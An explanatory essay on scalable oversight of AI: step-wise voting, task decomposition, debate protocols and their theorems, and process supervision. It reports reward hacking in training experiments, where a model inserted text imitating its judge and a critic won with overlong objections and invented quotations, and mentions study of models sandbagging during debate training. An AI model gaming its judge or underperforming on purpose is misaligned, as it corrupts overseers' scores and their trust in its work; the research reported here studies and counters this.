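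Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to a model for every move. Each call gave the model the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a simple procedure. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new positions, which went into the next call.

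The model, GPT-4.1 mini, was small and cheap, and it typically got about one move in a thousand wrong. At that rate, a run of a million moves would almost certainly fail, so the researchers asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. They also threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because when the model wrote at length about such a simple move, its reasoning had usually gone wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

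Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree. Voting continues until one answer leads by k votes.

Consider a race that the right answer wins with k + j votes to j. Any particular order of those votes has probability p^(k+j) × (1−p)^j. Now swap every vote, so that right becomes wrong and wrong becomes right. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image race, which has probability (1−p)^(k+j) × p^j. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

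(p / (1−p))^k

for any value of j. Every race that the right answer wins has one such mirror image, so the right answer is (p / (1−p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. One side must eventually win, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and

P(one step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all s of them right is this number multiplied by itself s times:

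P(all steps are right) = (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, on a task of exactly one million steps, this gives:

| Lead needed (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes an error on a given step about 99 times rarer. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks remain practical. GPT-4.1 mini was more than 99% accurate on most moves, so a lead of three was enough. If it was wrong once in a thousand votes, the formula gives about a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle.

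Voting depends on the pieces being small. A model that is right 99% of the time on single moves would get 1,000 moves in a row right only about once in 23,000 attempts. To vote on whole sequences, the researchers would typically have to generate tens of thousands of them to get even two correct ones that matched.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that errors are independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice, which gave the researchers some evidence for this. But a random sample of that size has only about a 1% chance of including any particular move out of a million. In the full run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independence would predict, though discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these cases.

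Move 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one list began with 14 and ended with 2. In the wrong answers that the researchers printed, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and put disk 13 on it. Luckily, those answers gave different resulting positions, so they counted as different candidates, which divided the wrong votes.

If the model had made the same mistake in 60% of votes, voting would have made the right answer less likely. If an answer needed a lead of three votes to win, the right one would win 23% of the time, and with a lead of ten, less than 2%. One such step in a million would probably ruin the run. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a later voting system, states as an assumption that calls with different random seeds make independent errors. A new seed changes which words the model picks, but it doesn't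 correct a misunderstanding that all the calls share.

The method also needs each step to have one right answer that the software can recognise by an exact match. Two good answers to "is there another explanation for the rise in attendance?" might share hardly any words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to decide which answers mean the same thing, but that would add another opaque judgment to every vote.

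Finally, the researchers supplied both the split and the procedure. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and they chose it to test whether models can follow instructions, not whether they can devise them. The error rate was also easy to measure because the right move was always known. The run is therefore good evidence that unreliable workers can carry out a known procedure reliably, but much weaker evidence about questions for which nobody has a procedure.

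In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues also let models propose how to split the task, and had other model calls vote on the proposals. The system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right. Multiplication, however, has exact answers and a method that children learn at school. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) concludes that splits designed by people suit tasks with well-known processes and give more consistent results, but adapt poorly to unusual cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a simple fixed workflow can be preferable to a more elaborate one.

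### When one wrong answer becomes the next question

Research on AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, suggests that errors in everyday work are far from independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined runs of 20 to 200 steps in software engineering, computer use and science. A wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. If 1% of steps normally fail, then 11–14% of steps that follow a mistake would fail. Late in a run, most errors result from earlier ones.

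A worker who receives a wrong intermediate value may handle it correctly and still pass on a wrong result. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes an agent that forgets a filter when it selects data. Every later table and calculation uses the wrong data, so the final report is internally consistent but wrong. The faulty line of code caused the same problem for the relay players.

Voting on every step can stop an error before the next worker receives it, but it doesn't help with an error in the original instructions, because all the voters start from them.

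Another option is to give the model less to do. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) recommends writing ordinary programs for the parts of a task that follow fixed rules and leaving only the remainder to a model. Its experiments covered nine models, from one small enough for a laptop to one near the frontier. All nine scored the same on the parts that had been split up this way, but stronger models still did better on the one task that resisted splitting.

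This is good for assurance because people can inspect the programs and thoroughly test the job left to a small model. But a task that can't be reduced further still depends on a strong model whose reasoning people can't follow.

### Judgments that experts cannot take apart

Many valuable judgments may be hard to split into smaller ones. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why. If the nurse can't list the observations behind that feeling, nobody can turn them into sub-questions.

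Ought encountered a mild form of this with the film reviews. One paragraph on Ebert's site describes a woman who meets a racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has a stranger spoil the book she is reading. No single sentence praises the film, but the whole paragraph makes it sound good, which a judge who saw only one sentence would miss.

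Other problems need one person to have several kinds of knowledge. John Wentworth, who also argued that understandable parts may not make an understandable whole, thinks people who have worked in real companies will recognise how badly humans split up intellectual work. In the discussion that followed, an engineer recalled that the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, which a laser specialist who saw only a question about lasers would never have suggested. The engineer's teams of ten worked well because everyone constantly explained things to everyone else, which people answering small, independent questions cannot do.

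Short tasks also limit what each worker can learn. A worker with one day can't master calculus, let alone use it to develop new physics. Christiano once guessed that a ten-level tree of workers, each with one day and ten sub-questions to delegate, might start without calculus and arrive at general relativity. That would take more than a billion days of work in total, and he added that most people were less optimistic.

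Christiano and colleagues point out that amplification doesn't need an efficient team. If ten copies of a model do even slightly better together than one does alone, the next model can learn from the improvement. Supporters also note that the copies can work one after another and have no careers or rival departments to protect. This removes some of the worst problems of human organisations, though probably not all. Wentworth imagines a worker deep in the tree who ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, well-meaning workers may pass it all the way up, even if it is false.

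A stronger answer in the case of expert intuition is that the trained model can have intuitions of its own. Amplification lets the model replace the tree's slow reasoning with a quick overall impression, much as a nurse's training eventually becomes a feeling about a patient. This may well keep the method capable, but it gives up the written sub-answers, which were the reason to trust the tree.

For assurance, it may be better to accept that some parts of a question can't be split. Wentworth objects that one such part is enough to defeat a plan that relies on splitting everything. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base all of AI safety on factored cognition, but the ministry has a more modest aim. It can still look up the sources, compare the figures, and have its statistician answer only the one question that needs expert judgment.

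Even when every question can be split, the number of answers remains a problem. No official could read a billion answers, and a random sample would almost certainly miss a single bad answer that the conclusion depended on. The official would need someone who knows where the bad answer is and has a reason to reveal it.

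## Debate about one branch of a large argument

A second model could do that job. In *debate*, two models argue opposing sides, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge, usually a person, decides only the last point they disagree on.

### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models. Two models receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which model gave more true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

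Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One model answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it until the first model points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second model replies that an express service takes only two weeks. This continues until one model can't add anything that might change the judge's mind. Neither model lists everything that matters about the two places. If the first model switched to Hawaii halfway through, it would lose, because it would have abandoned its original answer.

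A debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's opening move was good, but can count the score when two champions finish a game. The score is evidence about the opening move because each player had an incentive to look for the best reply to the other's moves.

The judge doesn't need to know how either model works. The trusted base is the judge's own decision about the last point, the rules of the game, and the assumption that the losing model would have found a better objection if there had been one. Irving and colleagues state this assumption as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can settle whether it holds in a particular setting.

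"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that received only a few pixels of each image. When two competing agents chose which six pixels it received, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

After training, the winning model can answer questions without a debate, so the user has no argument to inspect, as in amplification. The reason to trust its answers is that dishonest answers tended to lose during training, so that trust depends on how well the judge and the opposing model performed then.

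### What unlimited debaters could settle

In theory, debate can greatly extend what a judge can check. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and the judge can only add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime. One model, the *defender*, gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the other model, the *critic*, points out which half. The defender splits that half in the same way. After 40 halvings only one number remains, and the judge tests it.

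Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. An amount of time or memory is "reasonable" here if doubling the length of the question multiplies it by at most a fixed factor. A judge with a reasonable amount of time can solve some problems alone, and with one adviser can also solve problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can correctly answer any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Some of these problems seem to take so long that each extra symbol in the question could double the time needed.

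The judge may not have to read much either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made of s elementary logical operations. The defender writes down the result of every operation, and the critic gives the position of one that is wrong. The judge reads that position, the operation's result and its two inputs, which takes

log₂(s) + 3

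bits. For a billion operations this is about 33 bits, or roughly the information in 33 yes-or-no answers.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The critic in the debate about primes has to know which half is wrong, and may have to count the primes to find out. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

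### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to prevent these tricks. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater that had seen the debate only up to that statement. In these experiments, a teammate played the copy.

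The researchers couldn't find a rule to stop the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can be sure that the conclusion is false and still not know which step to challenge.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Suppose a dishonest defender says RSA-2048 is prime. It picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X except itself. The critic can run the quick test, so it knows at least one of these claims is false. But if it could reliably say which, it could also find the factors. The defender can keep splitting the claims into narrower ranges, nearly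 all of which contain no factor.

This example would probably not fool a judge, because the honest model could explain that the quick test is much easier to verify than a search for factors. But Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic, exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each statement again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

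As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could do something similar in ordinary English for every physics question they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. Honest arguments didn't look very different from dishonest ones. One honest argument had about 30 statements when less than half of it was written out, and a mistake in any one of many statements could have undermined it. The debaters' confidence in the simplest statements differed by at most about four percentage points (100% versus 96%), so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to favour the honest side.

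Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, so it looks to the judge much like an honest argument, in which every step the judge checks is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it probably contains no mistake, and another who says it probably does. The honest debater may have a good reason for suspicion that is hard to share, such as a feeling from many earlier physics problems that this approach tends to get messy.

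This greatly weakens the theoretical guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only a reasonable amount of computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions whose whole argument the debaters could write out and check. In that case, the debaters may as well write out the whole argument and have a model trained to imitate human judgment check every step.

### Writing out the whole argument

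*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a method based on this idea. The defender writes out a complete argument in steps that a human could judge. The critic predicts what a human would say about each step and points to one that seems wrong. A human judges only that step.

In this form of debate, an honest model provably needs to do little more work than it would take to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument gets. The proof covers human judges who vary at random in their answers, and researchers have checked the main theorem for that case in Lean. When a trained model is in use, no human judges the debate. The critic still looks for flaws, and the user accepts the defender's answer unless the critic objects.

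Debate could help check documents such as laws and contracts, in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected official who gained enormous power in New York by slipping a few key phrases into laws he drafted. Debate would be like having an equally skilled opponent read every draft for such phrases.

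However, the complete argument may be far too long. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, but explaining each one to a human takes another 1,000. The full argument then has a million steps. The defender could instead write only its own 1,000 steps, let the critic choose one, and explain that one, for about 2,000 steps in all. But the critic would then have to choose before seeing the explanations, so a dishonest defender could again use an obfuscated argument.

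One possible answer is to let the critic test whether the defender can solve this kind of sub-problem. For example, the critic could multiply two large primes and ask the defender which range contains a factor of the product. The critic already knows the answer, so it would soon detect a defender that is only guessing. The 2024 post describes cases where this approach works and others where it fails.

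### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version, in which the defender splits its claim into parts and the critic only estimates how likely each part is to be true. The defender then disputes one of these estimates, saying whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and a human judges the last part reached. The defender gets a larger reward for exposing a larger error.

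Suppose a dishonest defender splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The critic gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The defender will probably pick a true part, so it exposes an error of only 10 percentage points in the critic's estimates. If it obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point. A defender that can't locate the flaw in its own argument therefore has little to gain.

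But a dishonest critic could give the same estimates for an honest argument. If all ten parts are true and the conclusion needs all of them, the critic can insist that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Every estimate is off by only 10 points, yet together they imply that the conclusion is false. The protocol therefore works only for honest arguments whose conclusions still hold when the estimates for their parts are slightly wrong.

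The exact condition is *ρ-stability* (rho-stability). Suppose each part's correct answer changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the verdict then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the changes in different parts are correlated. In the example with ten parts, ε is 0.1 and the verdict is certain to change, so ρ must be at least 10. The protocol also multiplies the possible reward by ρ at each level down, so that an honest defender that eventually catches the critic in a lie gains more than it lost earlier.

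An honest critic can defeat a false claim even if the claim is unstable. Stability matters only for whether an honest defender can win. If the defender can find only unstable splits, the protocol rejects a claim that may well be true, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false one.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. It requires training to give the critic time to adapt to each new version of the defender. In the theorem, the critic's work grows at least eightfold with every extra part, so each split can have only a few parts. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error.

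### How many wrong answers would change the verdict

Those three and a colleague then designed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The defender splits a claim into q parts and answers each one. The critic can win immediately by showing that the verdict is too sensitive to mistakes in those answers. Otherwise the critic picks one part at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and the debate continues with that part. A human judges the last part they reach.

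The critic doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. It only needs to understand the combination rule well enough to see which wrong answers could matter. To choose its probabilities, it gives every part i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Any set of answers whose reversal would change the verdict must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is called the *fractional block sensitivity*:

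ρ = smallest possible t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

The critic picks part i with probability tᵢ/ρ, where ρ is the same number as in ρ-stability. If the defender's conclusion is false, correcting the defender's wrong answers would change the verdict, so the weights tᵢ of those answers must sum to at least 1. The critic therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 96 published papers support it, and the defender says that 64 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 48 papers support it, so the defender must be wrong about at least 16 of the 64. The critic picks one of the 64 at random and has at least a 16/64, or 1/4, chance of catching a lie. In this example, ρ = 4.

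Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 50 support the claim. One wrong answer would overturn the majority, so a random check of the 50 might have only a 1/50 chance of finding it, and ρ = 50. If all q parts must be true, one wrong answer makes the conclusion false, so ρ = q, which would be 20 for the ministry's 20 questions about school meals. But if the defender says that the report *fails* because one source is invented, ρ is 1, because the critic only needs to check that source.

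The debate repeats this at every level, so after d levels it catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. On average, it takes at most ρᵈ debates to catch one. Someone who checked the whole tree would have to judge qᵈ final questions. With three levels and the same kind of split at each, the numbers are:

| Split at each level | q | ρ | Questions in the whole tree (q³) | Average debates needed, at most (ρ³) |
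|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 of 96 papers support the claim | 96 | 4 | 884,736 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 99 | 50 | 970,299 | 125,000 |
| All 99 parts must be true | 99 | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

With ρ = 4, the judge can be 99% sure of catching a false claim after 293 debates, each ending in a single human judgment. When all the parts must be true, random debates are no better than checking everything.

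Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol of this kind can do fundamentally better. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is wrong with a probability of at most ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

human judgments. With ρ = 4, three levels and 99% reliability, this comes to 63. The bound applies even if the critic is honest and can see the whole tree. It counts the critic's own predictions of human judgments as well as the judge's decisions, so it doesn't contradict the 2023 method, in which a human judges one step but the critic has to consider them all.

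The new protocol also has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. The guarantee applies to every individual question, and honest play is each model's best strategy whatever the other model does.

### What the theorems assume about people and arguments

All these proofs treat human judgment as a black box, meaning that the models can question it but cannot see how it produces its answers. The lower bound depends on this and on the final questions all being different. Classical results show that a checker can do much better if it can read the program that produces the answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment in this way, but hope that a weaker assumption might help.

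A bigger practical problem is that the theorems define the black box's answers as correct. Some versions allow for people who answer inconsistently, but none can correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. If judges tend to accept a certain kind of bad statistical argument, a debate that ends with such an argument will reach the wrong result, even if the critic is honest. *Avoiding Obfuscation* mentions systematic human error as a problem for future work, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in how they phrase the parts.

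The theorems also assume that an honest defender can find a robust split and answer all of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement when human judgments are fuzzy, because an argument that needs every one of many uncertain answers to be right deserves suspicion. The ministry, for example, could ask whether attendance rose in most of 96 districts instead of relying on one table. Mathematical proofs can rarely be split this way, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims in Lean and using debate for the rest.

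It is far from clear that everything else has a robust split. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check. Like the experienced nurse, a debater may have knowledge that it cannot put into a short argument. Barnes and Christiano also wanted a way to tell honest but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones, but the newer protocols reject both. This protects the judge from false claims, though it can also discard much of a capable model's knowledge.

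Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They show that a single untrusted model can instead convince a checker of a result, provided the result would stay the same if a small share of the human answers were wrong. If that share is 1%, one of their methods needs on the order of 100 human judgments, however many the full calculation uses. This method assumes that the model cannot break certain codes. Li and colleagues point out that it also requires the calculation to be fixed in advance, whereas debaters can split a question as they go.

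Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such method can work for every calculation. If the result depends on every answer being correct, the checker has to check them all. It therefore seems that these methods depend largely on the argument being robust, and that adding an opponent cannot fully make up for a fragile one.

### Training models to debate

Until recently, most experiments had existing models debate without training them to win. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate helped a weaker model judge code, logic and mathematics better than advice from one side did, but only if the judge was already capable enough.

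*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports what is probably the most informative training experiment so far. *Reward hacking* means that a model learns to exploit mistakes in how its work is scored instead of getting better at the task. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers had them, so they could measure how often it was fooled.

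In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge scored it. The model soon learned to insert text that imitated the judge or an approving critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text, and almost all did by 60% of the way through. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its scores kept going up while the number of correct solutions went down.

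In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's accuracy then stayed about the same for much longer. At its best, the model got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of that gap. The model's accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is more important because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

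When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting how much it could write and think, the baseline failed faster. Letting the defender reply to the critic made up for most of the loss. But the weaker judge also made cheating easier, and the critic learned to invent quotations and accuse the defender of misreading the problem.

The critic could hack even the normal judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a hacked judge unless developers restrict the players. In a similar experiment they discuss, the solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

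Another experiment tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. When rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, the critic learned to do so accurately. When rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent. So knowing that a solution is wrong isn't enough to win a debate about it, even in mathematics.

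Other attempts have been less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the prover-estimator protocol on questions about long texts. They reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied a different danger, that a model might deliberately do badly on certain topics during debate training. Training can only reinforce behavior that the model produces, so a model that never does its best on a topic may avoid being changed there.

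Kenton and colleagues' results are good evidence that a critic can keep a weak judge from being fooled, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about following one branch of a large argument, because each debate had only a solution, an objection and sometimes a reply, and nobody split the problem into a tree. The judge model could also solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, which a person overseeing a far more capable model could not do.

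The judge was also instructed to decide only whether the final answer was correct. Even if the critic found a bad step, the judge had to work out whether the answer was still right, which is often harder than confirming the mistake. A solution with faulty reasoning could therefore win if its answer was correct.

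## Rewarding each step of a model's reasoning

Much of the training of reasoning models depends only on final answers, as the judge's verdicts did in Google DeepMind's debate experiment. In *reinforcement learning*, software scores a model's output and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer scores as high as sound reasoning.

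Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the two sixes. The answer is right, but the same method fails on 15/54, where cancelling the fives also gives 1/4 and the correct answer is 5/18.

*Outcome supervision* gives the whole solution one reward:

R = 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

*Process supervision* gives each of the solution's H steps its own reward:

r₁, r₂, …, r_H, where r_h is the grade for step h

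Outcome supervision gives full marks to the solution that cancelled the sixes, but process supervision gives the cancelling step a zero, and training then makes the model less likely to repeat it.

### Approving steps that people understand

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the lab behind the film-review experiment, made the safety case for process supervision in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). Training on outcomes tries many variations of a model's behaviour and keeps those that score well, whatever the reason. If the scoring has a flaw, training will also keep behaviour that exploits it, and the developers may never find out. If people instead grade each step by whether it makes sense to them, training reinforces a step only when somebody approved of it, and not for effects that people could not see.

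Rewarding steps is also useful when outcomes take years to appear. A ministry that asks a model which school policy to adopt may have to wait twenty years for the result, but it can grade the reasoning today. Stuhlmüller and Byun also warned that whichever approach became established, rewarding steps or rewarding outcomes, would be hard to abandon.

This answers the regress argument differently from the approaches in earlier sections. It bases trust on who approved each step during training and on what basis, so no one has to follow the model's computation or even check its answers once it is in use. But this only works if people understand the steps they approve and the model behaves in use as it did in training. A model could also learn to write steps that people like while reaching its answers in some other way.

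### Eight hundred thousand step labels

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision in 2022 on school-level word problems. Outcome supervision produced about as many right answers as process supervision and needed less labelling. But reducing reasoning errors in solutions with the right final answer, from 14.0% for the best earlier system to 3.4%, required either human feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. (A *reward model* is a second model trained to predict the grade that a person or a test would give.) Oddly, the predictions of a reward model trained only on final answers matched people's step labels more closely than the final-answer labels it was trained on.

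The following year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems as good, bad or neutral. They used these labels to train a *process reward model*, or step scorer, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the solution. They then had a model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and kept the highest-scoring one, which had the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a scorer trained on final answers and 70% for a majority vote.

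Lightman and colleagues used their scorer to choose among finished solutions. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score highly, which would have been a much harder test of the scorer.

### Why developers went back to final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It gave three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because models label steps unreliably and people label them too slowly. And a model trained against a step scorer will inevitably learn to exploit it, so the developers would have to keep retraining the scorer. DeepSeek still thought step scorers were useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in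 training.

R1 learned mostly from rewards that a program could compute, by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running the model's code. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes this approach as a core driver of progress in reasoning models. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

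This stops working when every solution in the group is wrong, because none is above average. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight solutions, the chance that all of them fail is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. In a set of hard mathematics problems that Agrawal and colleagues used, 83% gave a small model no reward at all, and 78% still gave none after a full round of training. A reward for individual steps would at least tell such a model which of its failures came closest.

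### The step scorer is a model too

The regress argument applies fully to a process reward model, which splits one grade into many, because a neural network that nobody can follow produces every one of them. Agrawal and colleagues trained a model to raise the product of its step scores. The product rose, but the share of answers that a program confirmed as correct stayed flat. A single biased step score can distort the product, and a model can raise its score through any stylistic habit that the scorer rates highly.

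The scorers also did worse on harder problems, where people would need them most. On a standard set of problems, high scores went mostly to correct solutions, but on harder sets many correct solutions got low scores.

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy is to use the scorer only when the program has nothing to offer. If some solutions in a group are right and others wrong, the program alone decides the rewards. If all are wrong, each step earns credit according to the scores of that step and the ones after it, measured against the average for the group:

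advantage = (c − average c) / spread of c

where c is the sum of the scores from that step onwards. A trick that adds the same amount to every c, or multiplies them all by the same positive number, changes nothing in this formula. The method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion stored numbers and 12% for one with 7 billion, and it reduced reward hacking.

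The protection is only partial. A trick usually starts in a few of a model's solutions, and it would still raise their scores above the average. The scorer also takes over only on problems the model cannot solve, which tend to be hard ones, where its scores are least reliable. Still, no correct solution can lose out on these problems, because the group contains none.

### Steps that a program can check

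A program could also grade the steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes a method from the company CoreThink AI that leaves the large model unchanged and learns an explicit program around it. The program consists of small operations, some of them ordinary code and others small language models. Each operation's output must satisfy a contract.

One operation expands abbreviations and technical terms. A small model decides which terms to expand, and ordinary code then checks that every original word is still there in the same order and that every inserted phrase comes from a fixed dictionary. The model could still pass this check after expanding an abbreviation in a way the writer didn't mean. When the program first turns raw text into structured records, code also checks that each text field is an exact copy of part of the source. Bhat considers this check the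 most important, because later steps assume those records match the input and could not detect a mistake in them.

Bhat distinguishes *deterministic* contracts, which code checks exhaustively, from *empirical* ones, which catch some bad outputs without proving that the rest are good. Four of the ten operations are entirely code. The other six each contain a learned part, and their contracts are partly empirical. On a programming benchmark and a customer-service dialogue benchmark, the programs beat reinforcement learning on the same budget by an average of 27.8 percentage points. The company tested its own method. Bhat makes no claim for tasks such as summarising, where quality is a matter of judgment.

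Bhat also cites Kamoi and colleagues, who in 2026 trained step scorers on labels from formal verification tools instead of people. The tools give exact labels, as a proof kernel would, but the scorer is still a neural network and may misjudge steps unlike the ones the tools could label.

### Learning to judge steps from right and wrong answers

Step labels may not be necessary for training. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to judge finished solutions. The judge writes out its thoughts, marks each step as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward depends only on the verdict, but a judge that notices a bad step is more likely to reach the right verdict, so training favours careful checking.

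One problem in their examples involved raising 0 to a very large power. The solution used the rule that any positive number to the power of 0 is 1, and gave 1 as the answer. A small judge rejected the answer because 0 was the base here, not the exponent.

The researchers tested the judges on ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or confirm that there is none. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 60.3 out of 100 before this training, which used only 3,200 labelled solutions, and 85.2 after it. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training, and a somewhat larger model trained on Lightman's human step labels scored 56.5.

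Fan and colleagues also prove how much the judge's written thoughts must reveal about the steps. Let D be whether the solution is right, Y the true step labels, R what the judge represents internally before it starts writing, and P the share of verdicts it gets wrong. H measures uncertainty in bits, and H_b(P) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability P. Then

information about the steps ≥ H(D|R) − H_b(P) − H(D|Y,R)

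Suppose a judge starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a solution is right, equivalent to a coin flip, and ends up wrong 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits. Suppose also that the true step labels would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. The judge's thoughts must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If the step labels left 0.5 bits of uncertainty instead, that minimum would fall to 0.03 bits.

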